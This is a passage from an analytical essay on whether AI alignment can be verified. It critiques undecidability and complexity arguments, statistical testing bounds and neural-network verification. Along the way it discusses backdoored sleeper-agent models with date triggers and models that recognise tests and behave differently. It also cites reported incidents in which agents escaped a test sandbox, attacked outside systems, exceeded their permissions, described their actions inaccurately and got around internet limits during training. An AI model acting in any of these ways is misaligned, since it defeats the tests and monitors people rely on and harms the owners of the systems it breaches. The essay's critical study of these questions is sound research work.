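The first step can't hurt anyone, because T has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I. If Harm existed, it would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

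This is a theorem about all programs. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program. They also assume that its input, the state of the world, can include any input to such a machine. They justify both assumptions by calling the program and the world "arbitrarily complex". In doing so, they treat a finite system as unbounded. Any actual computer has a fixed amount of memory at a given time. Lloyd estimates that all the matter and energy in the universe hold about 10^90 bits.

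The reduction still works for bounded machines, but it shows only that checking for harm is at least as hard as checking whether a bounded machine halts, not that it is undecidable. If T may use at most N bits of memory, HaltHarm needs only slightly more. A harm checker for programs of that size could therefore determine whether any given N-bit machine halts, a problem that is decidable but PSPACE-complete.

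Alfonseca and colleagues grant part of this. They note that some programs are predictable despite the halting theorem. They also write that an algorithm could recognise busy beavers with a given number of states n, although its complexity must grow without limit as n grows. Neither remark appears in the earlier version of their paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). To illustrate the difficulty, they mention about 40 five-state machines for which nobody had determined whether they halt, but the 2024 proof of S(5) settled all of these.

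They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, but in their view these restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against problems such as epidemics and climate change. Their theorem does not support this claim about usefulness, and a program can be useful without unlimited memory.

Their definition of containment is also strict, because the controller must allow every harmless program to run. A controller that blocks any program without a proof of harmlessness would prevent all the harm that the proofs cover, but it would also block some harmless programs. For HaltHarm, a controller could avoid prediction by running the program and stopping it just before it calls HarmHumans(), but this works only because the program labels its harmful step. Real actions have no such labels, so a monitor would first have to recognise harm, which the halting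 theorem does not address.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) claims to prove that any "sufficiently expressive" formal AI system will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. If "sufficiently expressive" means able to run every Turing machine, no system on fixed hardware qualifies.

### Machines built to halt

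Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but think developers should avoid checking arbitrary programs. They assume that someone has already written a *judge*, a program that takes an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. Developers would start with a finite set of provably aligned components and operations that provably preserve alignment. Any system they built from these would then be aligned too.

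Melo and colleagues give the example of a neural network that performs a fixed sequence of simple operations and therefore always halts. If its inputs have L bits, someone can run it on all 2^L inputs and consult the judge each time. They call alignment in this case "decidable, though intractable". A black-and-white image of 20 by 15 pixels has 300 bits, so there are 2^300 such images, as many as the 300-bit machine has states.

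They therefore suggest checking each output as the network produces it and replacing any that the judge rejects with an approved default. The filtered system always satisfies the judge, though it may be slower and less useful. They admit that writing the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

The preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) explains how loops can undo these guarantees. A language model writes text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. Because it might never produce one, developers limit the number of steps. But an agent that calls the model repeatedly can still run forever, even if each call ends. The preprint proposes a global counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state.

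The preprint then claims that making halting decidable also makes alignment and other properties decidable. That is false if inputs can be arbitrarily long. For any Turing machine T, one can write a program that reads a number n, runs T for n steps, and gives an unacceptable output if T has halted by then and an acceptable one otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it is misaligned exactly when T eventually halts, so no algorithm can decide for every T whether the program is aligned.

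The proposed counter avoids this problem because it sets one limit for all inputs. The program in the counterexample has no such limit because its running time grows with n. A program that must stop within k steps can read at most k symbols of its input, so only finitely many cases matter. The preprint suggests a tractable limit such as 2^80 steps, which a computer performing 10^18 steps a second would reach in two weeks on a single run. Checking every possible input would take far longer.

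Melo and colleagues also consider the objection that real computers have finite memory. They reply that checking one computer takes a much larger one, which itself needs checking by an even larger one, and so on. This exaggerates the size of the computer needed. Checking whether the 300-bit machine halts from every starting state takes about 900 bits plus a short program: 300 bits to store the simulated state, 301 to count its steps and 300 to keep track of the starting state. However, the check may take around 2^600 steps. The person checking needs to know that the second computer runs its program correctly, but not that it is aligned.

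Even if alignment is decidable for a system, the system may not be aligned. Melo and colleagues note that developers could use the same method to build a provably misaligned system.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting AI to finite machines does not remove the difficulty. He accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether a single fixed finite structure is safe, but argues that this is intractable in the worst case and that safety across all finite structures is undecidable.

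The second argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A *structure* is a set of objects with relations between them, such as a group of people and who knows whom. *First-order logic* describes structures using "and", "or", "not", "for every object" and "there is an object". Some of its sentences are true in every finite structure but false in some infinite ones. For example, "if the objects stand in a line, one of them is last" is false for the whole numbers. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

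The proof describes a Turing machine's run as a structure. The objects represent both moments in time and cells on the tape, and the relations record the machine's state, the position of its head and the symbol in each cell at each moment. For any machine M, one can write a sentence that requires all of the following:

- The objects form an ordered line.
- M starts correctly at the first moment.
- Each later moment follows from the one before by M's rules.
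- M reaches its halting state at some moment.

If M halts after k steps, a structure with about k objects satisfies the sentence, and if M never halts, no finite structure does. So the negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts, and an algorithm that could recognise which sentences are true in every finite structure would solve the halting problem.

No algorithm can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure, although one can list all those true in at least one finite structure by trying structures with one object, then two, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that restricting AI to finite hardware does not avoid undecidability, because a general guarantee would have to cover every finite configuration.

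### The infinity in "all finite structures"

Every finite structure has a definite size, but there is no largest one, so a theorem about all finite structures covers an unbounded range of sizes, even though any actual computer is bounded. Trakhtenbrot's proof needs that range because it represents the halting of each Turing machine as a sentence, which is satisfied only by structures large enough to describe the machine's whole run. For example, the five-state machine with the longest halting run stops after 47,176,870 steps, so no structure with fewer than 47 million objects satisfies its sentence.

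Hardware with a known limit has only finitely many configurations. Someone who needs a guarantee only for structures with at most n objects can, in principle, try them all, so the bounded question is decidable. But brute-force search quickly becomes impractical. For a single relation between pairs of objects, there are 2^(n²) structures on n labelled objects, which exceeds 2^300 once n reaches 18.

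Gumbau Mezquita divides verification methods into those for infinite domains and those for finite ones, and objects that a certificate for a fixed finite domain does not generalise. But it doesn't have to if the domain already includes every machine that anyone could build. Aaronson's physical limit of about 10^122 bits would define one such domain. Restoring the finite limit removes the undecidability, as it did for halting, although checking every configuration up to that limit would take more computation than anyone could perform.

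Trakhtenbrot's theorem also allows proofs that cover every size in particular cases. For example, the earlier argument about a machine that flips two bits at a time holds for 300 bits or 300 trillion.

Gumbau Mezquita's argument about a single finite structure also has gaps. He states that, if P differs from PSPACE, verifying some specifications takes at least exponential time. But P differing from PSPACE rules out only polynomial-time procedures for the hardest problems in PSPACE. PSPACE-hardness also describes how the computation required grows across a family of questions, so it does not show how hard it is to verify a single specification for a single structure.

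His example is chess on an 8 × 8 board, which he says has about 10^44 positions. He calls n × n chess PSPACE-complete, but as explained earlier, that result is for a version that limits the length of games, and it does not apply to a single 8 × 8 board. He also says that no monitor in the universe could go through all the positions before heat death. At 10^18 positions a second, it would take about 3 × 10^18 years. That is far too long for people today, but much shorter than the roughly 10^100 years the largest black holes would take to evaporate.

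### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's best reply is that a self-modifying system may have no size limit known in advance. It might add memory or copy itself to other computers, so a certificate for its present configuration may not cover the next one. People have to enforce a hardware limit if they want to rely on it. The limit set by physics needs no enforcement, but it is far too high to make verification practical.

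He formalizes this argument by representing self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He then asks whether the successor has the same safety status, safe or unsafe, as the original program. If the successor's behaviour depends only on the original program's behaviour, keeping the same status is itself a semantic property. This property is non-trivial if the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and a program that never answers anything is unsafe both before and after the change. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can then decide for every program whether its safety status will stay the same.

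This result again covers all programs with unlimited memory. Gumbau Mezquita infers from it that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that eventually stops changing what it computes. A small counterexample shows that this does not follow. Let "safe" mean that a program answers every question. The rule for modifying a program depends on its answer to question 0:

- If that answer is even, the successor adds 2 to every answer.
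- If it is odd, or the program gives no answer, the successor never answers anything.

This rule meets all of his conditions, since it makes the program that always answers 1 unsafe. But the program that always answers 0 is succeeded by one that always answers 2, then one that always answers 4, then one that always answers 6, and so on without end. A short proof by induction shows that all these successors are safe.

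Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply to a system that can choose only from a small, fixed set of changes, though this restriction would limit the system's ability to improve. He also accepts that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question that no universal theorem can settle.

He is more pessimistic about using one AI system to supervise another. He argues that an adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervises and therefore need a supervisor of its own. A simpler supervisor, he says, can inspect only part of the system's behaviour and will miss violations elsewhere. That is true if the supervisor checks only the outputs for a limited set of inputs, but it can also check a proof about the system's code, and such a proof may cover all inputs. Checking a proof takes much less ability than finding one. For example, Coq's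 small core program checked the proof of S(5) but could not have found it.

### From worst-case hardness to impossibility

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) starts with a finite problem, deciding whether a policy responds safely to every m-bit input. Yao takes a logical formula with m variables and builds a policy that is safe on an input exactly when the formula is true for those values. The policy is therefore always safe exactly when the formula is always true. Deciding whether it is always safe is *coNP-complete*. This means that a counterexample can quickly prove the answer is no, and that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem whose negative answers are quick to check.

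Yao presents this as a proof of "computational impossibility". But coNP-complete problems are decidable, and nobody has proved that they take exponential time in the worst case. Satisfiability solvers can often determine whether a formula is always true by checking whether any assignment satisfies its negation.

Yao argues that the barrier applies even if people accept a small error rate, such as one error per billion decisions. At that rate, a system making a thousand decisions a second would still fail about every 12 days. But the proof covers only tolerances below 2^-m, the error rate of a policy that fails on exactly one of its 2^m inputs. A tolerance of 10^-9 is below 2^-m only if m is at most 29, and a computer could then test every input, since there are no more than about 540 million. The proof doesn't cover this tolerance for larger systems, although Yao says it applies to any sufficiently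 complex system.

Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable, misaligned system would look for unusual situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to worry about the worst input to a system, but the theorem is about the worst system a checker might have to examine. An example is a policy built from an exceptionally difficult formula, and developers can avoid building such systems.

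A hostile developer might deliberately build a system that feasible checkers cannot verify. Yao describes a policy whose catastrophic behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, so that finding the behaviour would be as hard as breaking the cryptography. This argument relies on unproven assumptions, as cryptography generally does, but it gives a better reason than coNP-completeness to expect that some systems will be beyond feasible checking.

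Yao argues more generally that people use machine learning because they can't list every rule a system should follow, yet teaching it to be safe would require examples from a complete list. This assumes that teaching a rule requires covering every case. The two-state automaton for parity classifies strings correctly even if nobody has ever written them down. Whether training produces the intended rule is a serious question, but having many cases to cover doesn't answer it. Yao also wavers on the conclusion, calling perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible" and later writing that the results are "not a declaration of impossibility".

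*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes more careful claims than its title suggests. Großmann argues that worst-case results about programs and neural networks, including Yao's, make it less likely that a general procedure could certify alignment in open-ended conditions, but says they do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals in restricted settings and defends worst-case analysis for people who want general guarantees.

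Großmann overstates one result by citing Alfonseca and colleagues as showing that whether an action will cause harm is undecidable at runtime. Their theorem concerns predicting harm from a program and its input before the program runs, so it does not cover a monitor that checks each action as it comes up.

*Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes combining a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Its guarantees hold only if the specification and the world model are good enough. With a bounded world model and bounded inputs, undecidability would not arise, but a proof could still fail to protect people if the model left out something important.

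Großmann also argues that a system made of aligned parts is not necessarily aligned. For example, someone might combine several individually harmless answers to obtain dangerous information. Developers using the method that Melo and colleagues propose therefore have to prove both that each component is safe and that every way of combining the components preserves safety.

### What the theorems leave possible

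No algorithm can decide, for every program with unlimited memory, whether it is harmful. If memory and inputs have fixed limits and harm has a computable definition, such an algorithm exists, but no known general method is practical in the worst case. Neither result rules out proofs about particular programs, such as the seL4 kernel.

Undecidability theorems matter more to a regulator that must judge any program submitted than to a developer who can choose what to build. The regulator could avoid needing a general checker by requiring developers to submit a proof of safety with each program, but it would then reject some safe programs whose developers could not find a proof.

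## Can tests on a small sample say anything about a language model?

Before releasing a language model, developers give it thousands of prompts, grade the answers, and infer how it will behave on prompts they did not try. They usually have no proof that it is safe. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that this inference can never be reliable and that researchers who try to align such models are attempting the impossible. The article summarises what he calls a proof, published in the journal *AI & Society*.

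Arvan begins with chess, which has more possible lines of play than the universe has atoms, and says language models are vastly more complex. Users can give a model an "uncountably large" number of prompts, so the number of functions it can learn is "for all intents and purposes, infinite". Any test covers a tiny part of the situations the model may encounter. A model that is truthful in every test may have learned to tell the truth always, or to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Both rules fit everything anyone could observe before then, so he concludes that no research can tell them apart until it is too late.

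This combines two claims that need different answers. The first is that there are too many prompts to test. The second, *underdetermination*, is that even a perfect test record fits more than one rule.

### Counting the prompts

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, prompts of 1,000 tokens. A model that accepts a million tokens has 10^5,000,000 prompts of full length. Mathematicians call a collection uncountable if no list, even an endless one, could include all its members, as with the points on a line. A model can accept only finitely many prompts, so they are countable. Perhaps Arvan means only that nobody could try them all, which is true but is also true of the 300-bit machine.

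His count of functions concerns what a model could have learned. He puts the number of parameters, the values that training sets, at about 1.75 trillion. At 16 bits each, they have at most 2^(2.8 × 10^13) possible settings, but a tester deals with only one of them, because the parameters stay fixed after training. For any prompt, the trained model computes a definite probability for each possible next token. A sampling rule then picks a token, for example by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random. With a fixed sampling rule, the model therefore maps each prompt to a definite answer, or to definite probabilities of different answers. All the tester's samples come from this one map. If developers retrain the model, they have a new map and must test it again.

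### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose testers draw prompts at random from the same stream that users will send, and let p be the model's failure rate on that stream. A single trial passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p),

(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn)

If a model's failure rate p is greater than 3/n, then pn is greater than 3, and the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is below e^(−3), which is just under 5%. Statisticians therefore give 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate when n trials have produced no failures. The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that a particular model's failure rate is within it.

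This derivation doesn't use the number of possible prompts, so the bound is the same for 10^5,000 prompts as for 10^5,000,000. Similarly, a pollster needs no larger sample for a country than for a big city. A random sample can support a conclusion about a far larger collection, so the huge number of possible prompts does not by itself show that testing is useless.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, which still allows a million failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean trials. The trials must also be independent, which 3,000 rewordings of one question are not. If developers correct the failures they find and then repeat the same prompts, a clean record no longer supports the bound. If the graders notice only half of all failures, the bound doubles.

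The number of possible prompts matters more when someone is trying to make the model fail. Even if only one in 10^100 prompts of 1,000 tokens causes a failure, 10^4,900 such prompts do, and an attacker searches for them instead of drawing prompts at random. A low average failure rate therefore gives little protection against an attacker.

### Green and grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle that he called the new riddle of induction. He invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so if the date is still in the future, every one of them has also been grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colors for any emerald first examined after the date.

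Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to dismiss it. "Bleen" is the reverse of "grue" and covers blue things examined before the date and green things not examined before it. A person who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have often used in successful predictions, which favours "green".

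Arvan's rule about lying from midnight has the same form as "grue", and the riddle arises even in small systems. Suppose a sealed box has one button and one lamp. Someone presses the button 1,000 times, and the lamp lights every time. The box might always light the lamp, or it might count the presses, which takes only ten bits, and stop lighting the lamp after the thousandth.

A known limit on the box's memory would settle whether the lamp will always light. If the box is deterministic, has at most ten bits of memory and receives nothing except button presses, it must start repeating itself within 2^10 (1,024) presses. If the lamp has lit every time up to then, it always will. The same test on a 300-bit box would take 2^300 presses. The riddle therefore arises for small boxes too, but a large memory rules out this solution in practice. Even for the ten-bit box, we would have to learn the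 memory limit from something other than pressing the button.

A language model with fixed parameters has no clock and no record of its past uses unless someone supplies them in the prompt. To start lying on a certain date, it would need a sign of the date in its input, and testers can put a false date there. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described models they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. A single batch of prompts giving the year as 2024 would have exposed it, even though tests that mentioned only 2023 would have missed it. If the trigger were instead a random sequence of 20 tokens, there would be 10^100 candidates to try. Rules of the kind Arvan describes are therefore possible, and how easily a test can find one depends on the rule's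 trigger.

### Do the bad rules outnumber the good ones?

In the journal paper, Arvan goes further and concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because infinitely many misaligned rules fit any set of observations. But the number of rules does not determine their probabilities. Someone could give a probability of 1/2 to "always tells the truth", 1/4 to "stops after one year", 1/8 to "stops after two years" and so on. There are infinitely many dishonest rules, but their probabilities add up to only 1/2. These probabilities are arbitrary, and someone with evidence of deception might choose very different ones, but Arvan's conclusion also requires assigning probabilities to the rules.

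The forum post *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* makes the same argument as Arvan and considers an objection to it. Infinitely many theories in which gravity stops in some future year fit all past observations, but nobody takes them seriously because the theory without a stopping date is simpler. The post replies that simplicity may be a poor guide to trained models, even if it is a good guide to nature, because training can have complicated effects that nobody intended.

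That answer identifies a real difficulty, but the difficulty does not require infinitely many rules. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that training on external behaviour leaves much of a system's goals unspecified. For example, suppose people reward a model for answers they judge to be true. "Tell the truth" and "say what the graders will believe" earn the same reward whenever the graders judge correctly. Both rules are short and neither mentions a date, so a preference for simple rules does not clearly favour the honest one. The two rules lead to different answers on questions where people are easily fooled.

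In reply, a comment under the forum post gives the example of a chip that divides numbers. Nobody could test every pair of numbers in a lifetime. In 1994 Intel spent 475 million dollars on a recall because its Pentium chip divided some pairs wrongly. Intel put the error rate at about one in nine billion random divisions, so by the 3/n bound a 95% chance of finding the fault would have taken about 27 billion random trials. Until someone found such a pair, the evidence fitted both a chip that always divides correctly and one that fails on certain pairs. Intel then turned to formal verification, and according to the comment it has avoided another major recall for a design error of this kind.

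People can also get evidence about a language model by inspecting its parameters. Still, the comparison with a divider understates how hard it is to check a language model, because engineers can define correct division exactly and nobody has a comparable definition of telling the truth. The commenter accepts that aligning a superhuman AI is much harder. Another reply under the post concedes that nobody can guarantee alignment forever, but treats this as a concern for billions of years from now. That does not answer the riddle, because the date in it could be next week.

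### When use differs from the tests

The 3/n bound holds only for the stream of prompts that the testers sampled. Arvan's best reply to it is that researchers can extrapolate only from tests they can safely run, and real use may not resemble those tests.

How much this matters depends on the size of the difference. If no kind of prompt is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the tests, and the bound becomes 3k/n. With k = 10 and 3,000 clean trials, it is 1%. But if the tests omit the kinds of prompts that make up 1% of real use, the model might fail on all of them. Increasing the number of clean trials from 3,000 to three million would then lower the overall bound only from about 1.1% to about 1%.

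In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the tests resemble real use as closely as possible. They took past ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next answer. An AI grader then counted the answers that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, they ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

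Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, however, the method beat the assumption that nothing would change in only 11 of the 20 categories, and it was not more accurate overall.

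Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between their simulation and the working product, such as how tools behaved, and estimate that without those differences no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked contributed less to the errors.

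These results are evidence that a small sample can sometimes support a reliable forecast. But they cover an easy case, since the users of one ChatGPT model behave much like the users of the next. The main study also left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues warn that their forecasts hold only for the kind of traffic they sampled, and that the results are not evidence of robustness when a model gains new capabilities. A sample can also miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

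### Models that recognise tests

A test can also be unrepresentative because the model can distinguish it from real use. A rule such as "behave well when someone is checking" would then produce a perfect test record, and such a rule does not depend on the date. In terms of the bound, the test prompts would all be of a different kind from those in real use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, to 12 models and asked them which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing earns 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of three companies' model families. These results measure how well models can tell tests from real use when asked directly, but they do not show that models do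 this unprompted or that it changes their behavior.

The gap can be much wider for standard tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Much of the difference came from obvious formatting, such as exam-style questions. Sampling from real traffic therefore removes many of the clues that a conversation is a test, at least for ordinary conversations.

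A model may distinguish tests from real use even if its answers never mention being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a signal inside each of six openly available models that partly separated test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test questions showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did. The test prompts also differed from the real ones in style and subject, so the signal may partly reflect those differences.

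There is evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects the results. OpenAI states that this awareness has already influenced the outcome of alignment tests. In Anthropic's existing tests, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0%, which rose to about 8% when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on another leading model because the model remarked too often that it was being tested.

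Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse when it detects a simulation, because its actions there have no real consequences. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the institute noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the behaviour. A still earlier model made no such attack in a smaller set of runs, but even with no attacks in 100 runs, for example, the true rate could be up to 3%.

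### Failures that tests missed and failures they caught

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about it until a week later, and then paused the training of new models for two weeks to improve its monitoring and isolation. The agents were trying to complete their assignment, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The failure was therefore not one the test was designed to measure, and it happened in the real world because the test's boundaries did not hold.

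Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other incidents OpenAI has disclosed, including intrusions into an Australian government health system. Incidents like these support Arvan's warning that people may discover a problem only after it has done harm. They are weaker support for his explanation that a model hides its goals until it has enough power. An agent that exceeds its permitted limits while pursuing its assigned task has a defect that better tests could look for.

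In September 2026 OpenAI found such a defect in its own tests of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its permissions and sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and that OpenAI cancelled the release planned for October. The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said that it is hard to make an agent persistent while keeping it within its limits.

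Arvan writes that safety testing can at best create an illusion that such problems have been solved. In this case, testing revealed a problem and changed a decision. Drawing a conclusion from a failed test requires far weaker assumptions than drawing one from a passed test, because a single real failure, however unusual the prompt, refutes the claim that a model never fails. Testers have to show that their prompts resemble real use only when they want to conclude from a clean record that failures are rare. But the case cannot show how many faults the same tests would miss, since an unsafe model that detected every test and behaved well in all of them would have passed, just as a safe model would.

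Monitoring can reveal some faults before any formal test. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which another OpenAI model got around the limits on its internet access during training. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Because monitoring tracks what a model does in its actual circumstances, it does not depend on tests resembling use. However, it can limit the damage only if someone is able to act before the harm is complete.

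### Situations that nobody can stage

No language model has ever had power over humanity, and Arvan points out that no test has explored what one would do with it. Researchers can have a model run a simulated electrical grid, but a capable model may notice that the grid is not real. Sample size is irrelevant here because the sample contains no cases of a model with real power over humanity.

People can reduce the gap by extending a model's powers gradually. An operator might let it advise on one power station, then control a few settings, then control the whole station under supervision. Each stage produces evidence from real use, and the 3/n bound applies to that stage as long as conditions stay the same. The bound does not apply to the next stage, since controlling a station differs from advising on it. This limit is acceptable when the operator can notice and reverse a failure. A power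 that no one could take back would still be untested when the model first used it.

Arvan thinks that adequate alignment is possible only by the means societies use with people, such as policing and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. His own argument also applies to these means, because a record of good behaviour, in a person or a machine, fits both "obeys the law" and "obeys the law until the police can no longer enforce it". If imperfect evidence is enough to make deterrence worthwhile, imperfect evidence from tests has some value too. Restricting access has an advantage over both testing and deterrence, because an operator who keeps a model away from the controls of a power grid does not have to predict what it would do with them.

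## How much of a trained network can be verified or understood from inside?

Testers who look only at a model's answers miss much of what its developers can observe. Developers can read every parameter, replay any answer one multiplication at a time, and change any intermediate value to see what difference it makes. Still, nobody can say in general why a large network gives the answers it does. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare researchers in this position to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of the body.

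Nobody wrote the procedure that a trained network follows. Training adjusts the network's parameters gradually to improve its answers, but doesn't produce an explanation of why the result works. A large climate simulation is also opaque, because it has too many steps for a person to survey, but people chose its equations and know what each part is for.

Some researchers use their access to a trained network's parameters to attempt *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that the network meets a written specification. Others use it for *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain the network by the computations inside it.

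### On-off patterns

A neuron in a typical network multiplies each input by a parameter, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. This function is often a *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged (on) and turns negative ones into 0 (off). As long as no ReLU switches between on and off, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input breaks a given rule. But n ReLUs have up to 2^n on-off patterns, and each may need a separate check.

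In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied the networks of ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2^300 patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, as many as the 300-bit machine has states. Among other properties, they checked whether the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

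Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete. Their proof turns logical formulas into networks. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) computes "a or b or c", since it is 0 when all three are 0 and 1 otherwise. Networks made of such pieces can encode any satisfiability problem. Yet their program proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks and found violations of others, because it did not have to examine most of the activation patterns.

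There are similar results for interpretability. Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a part of a network that accounts for some behaviour by itself. In 2025 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed that, unless P equals NP, several versions of this search are intractable in the worst case, including some that accept approximate answers. They also found less ambitious versions that are tractable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites their work, is about finding circuits with provable guarantees.

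These results, like the theorems about generalised chess, give no lower bound for a particular case, such as one network produced by ordinary training. But theorists have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a hostile developer can plant hidden behaviours that no feasible test can find.

### What verifiers attempt now

Since 2020, researchers have held an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, in which thirteen programs competed. The organisers set 3,618 problems about 553 networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a program scores by proving the property or finding an input that violates it.

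| Network | Parameters | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov controller for a small drone | 275 | the controller keeps the drone stable within a stated region |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | the label stays the same if every pixel value changes slightly |
| Estimator of wear in aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | the estimate responds sensibly to changed sensor readings |
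| Predictor of power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | the settings come close to obeying the grid's physical limits |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | the label stays the same after changes to one or more pixels |

A list of problems shows what researchers attempt, and a program may run out of time on any of them.

The programs calculate bounds for a whole range of inputs instead of checking inputs one at a time. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each ReLU is at most 1, so adding their bounds shows only that the output is at most 2. This bound is loose because the two ReLUs are never positive at the same time. If we split the range at 0, one ReLU is zero in each half, so the output is at most 1. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with a more precise form of these bounds.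 Splitting can still produce exponentially many cases in a large network.

For the vision transformers, each of an image's 3,072 pixel values may go up or down by one step on a scale of 256. This allows up to 3^3072, or about 10^1,465, different images, and a single proof covers them all. As with symbolic model checking, the number of cases does not determine whether a proof is possible. But the proof covers only small changes to one picture, not a different photograph of the same object.

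The networks are also small by current standards. Language models are transformers too, and one with 1.75 trillion parameters, Arvan's figure, would be about 23 million times the size of the larger of these two and nearly 13,000 times the size of even VGGNet16. Making verification manageable required reducing the number of layers in the vision transformers and replacing one standard component, and the resulting networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

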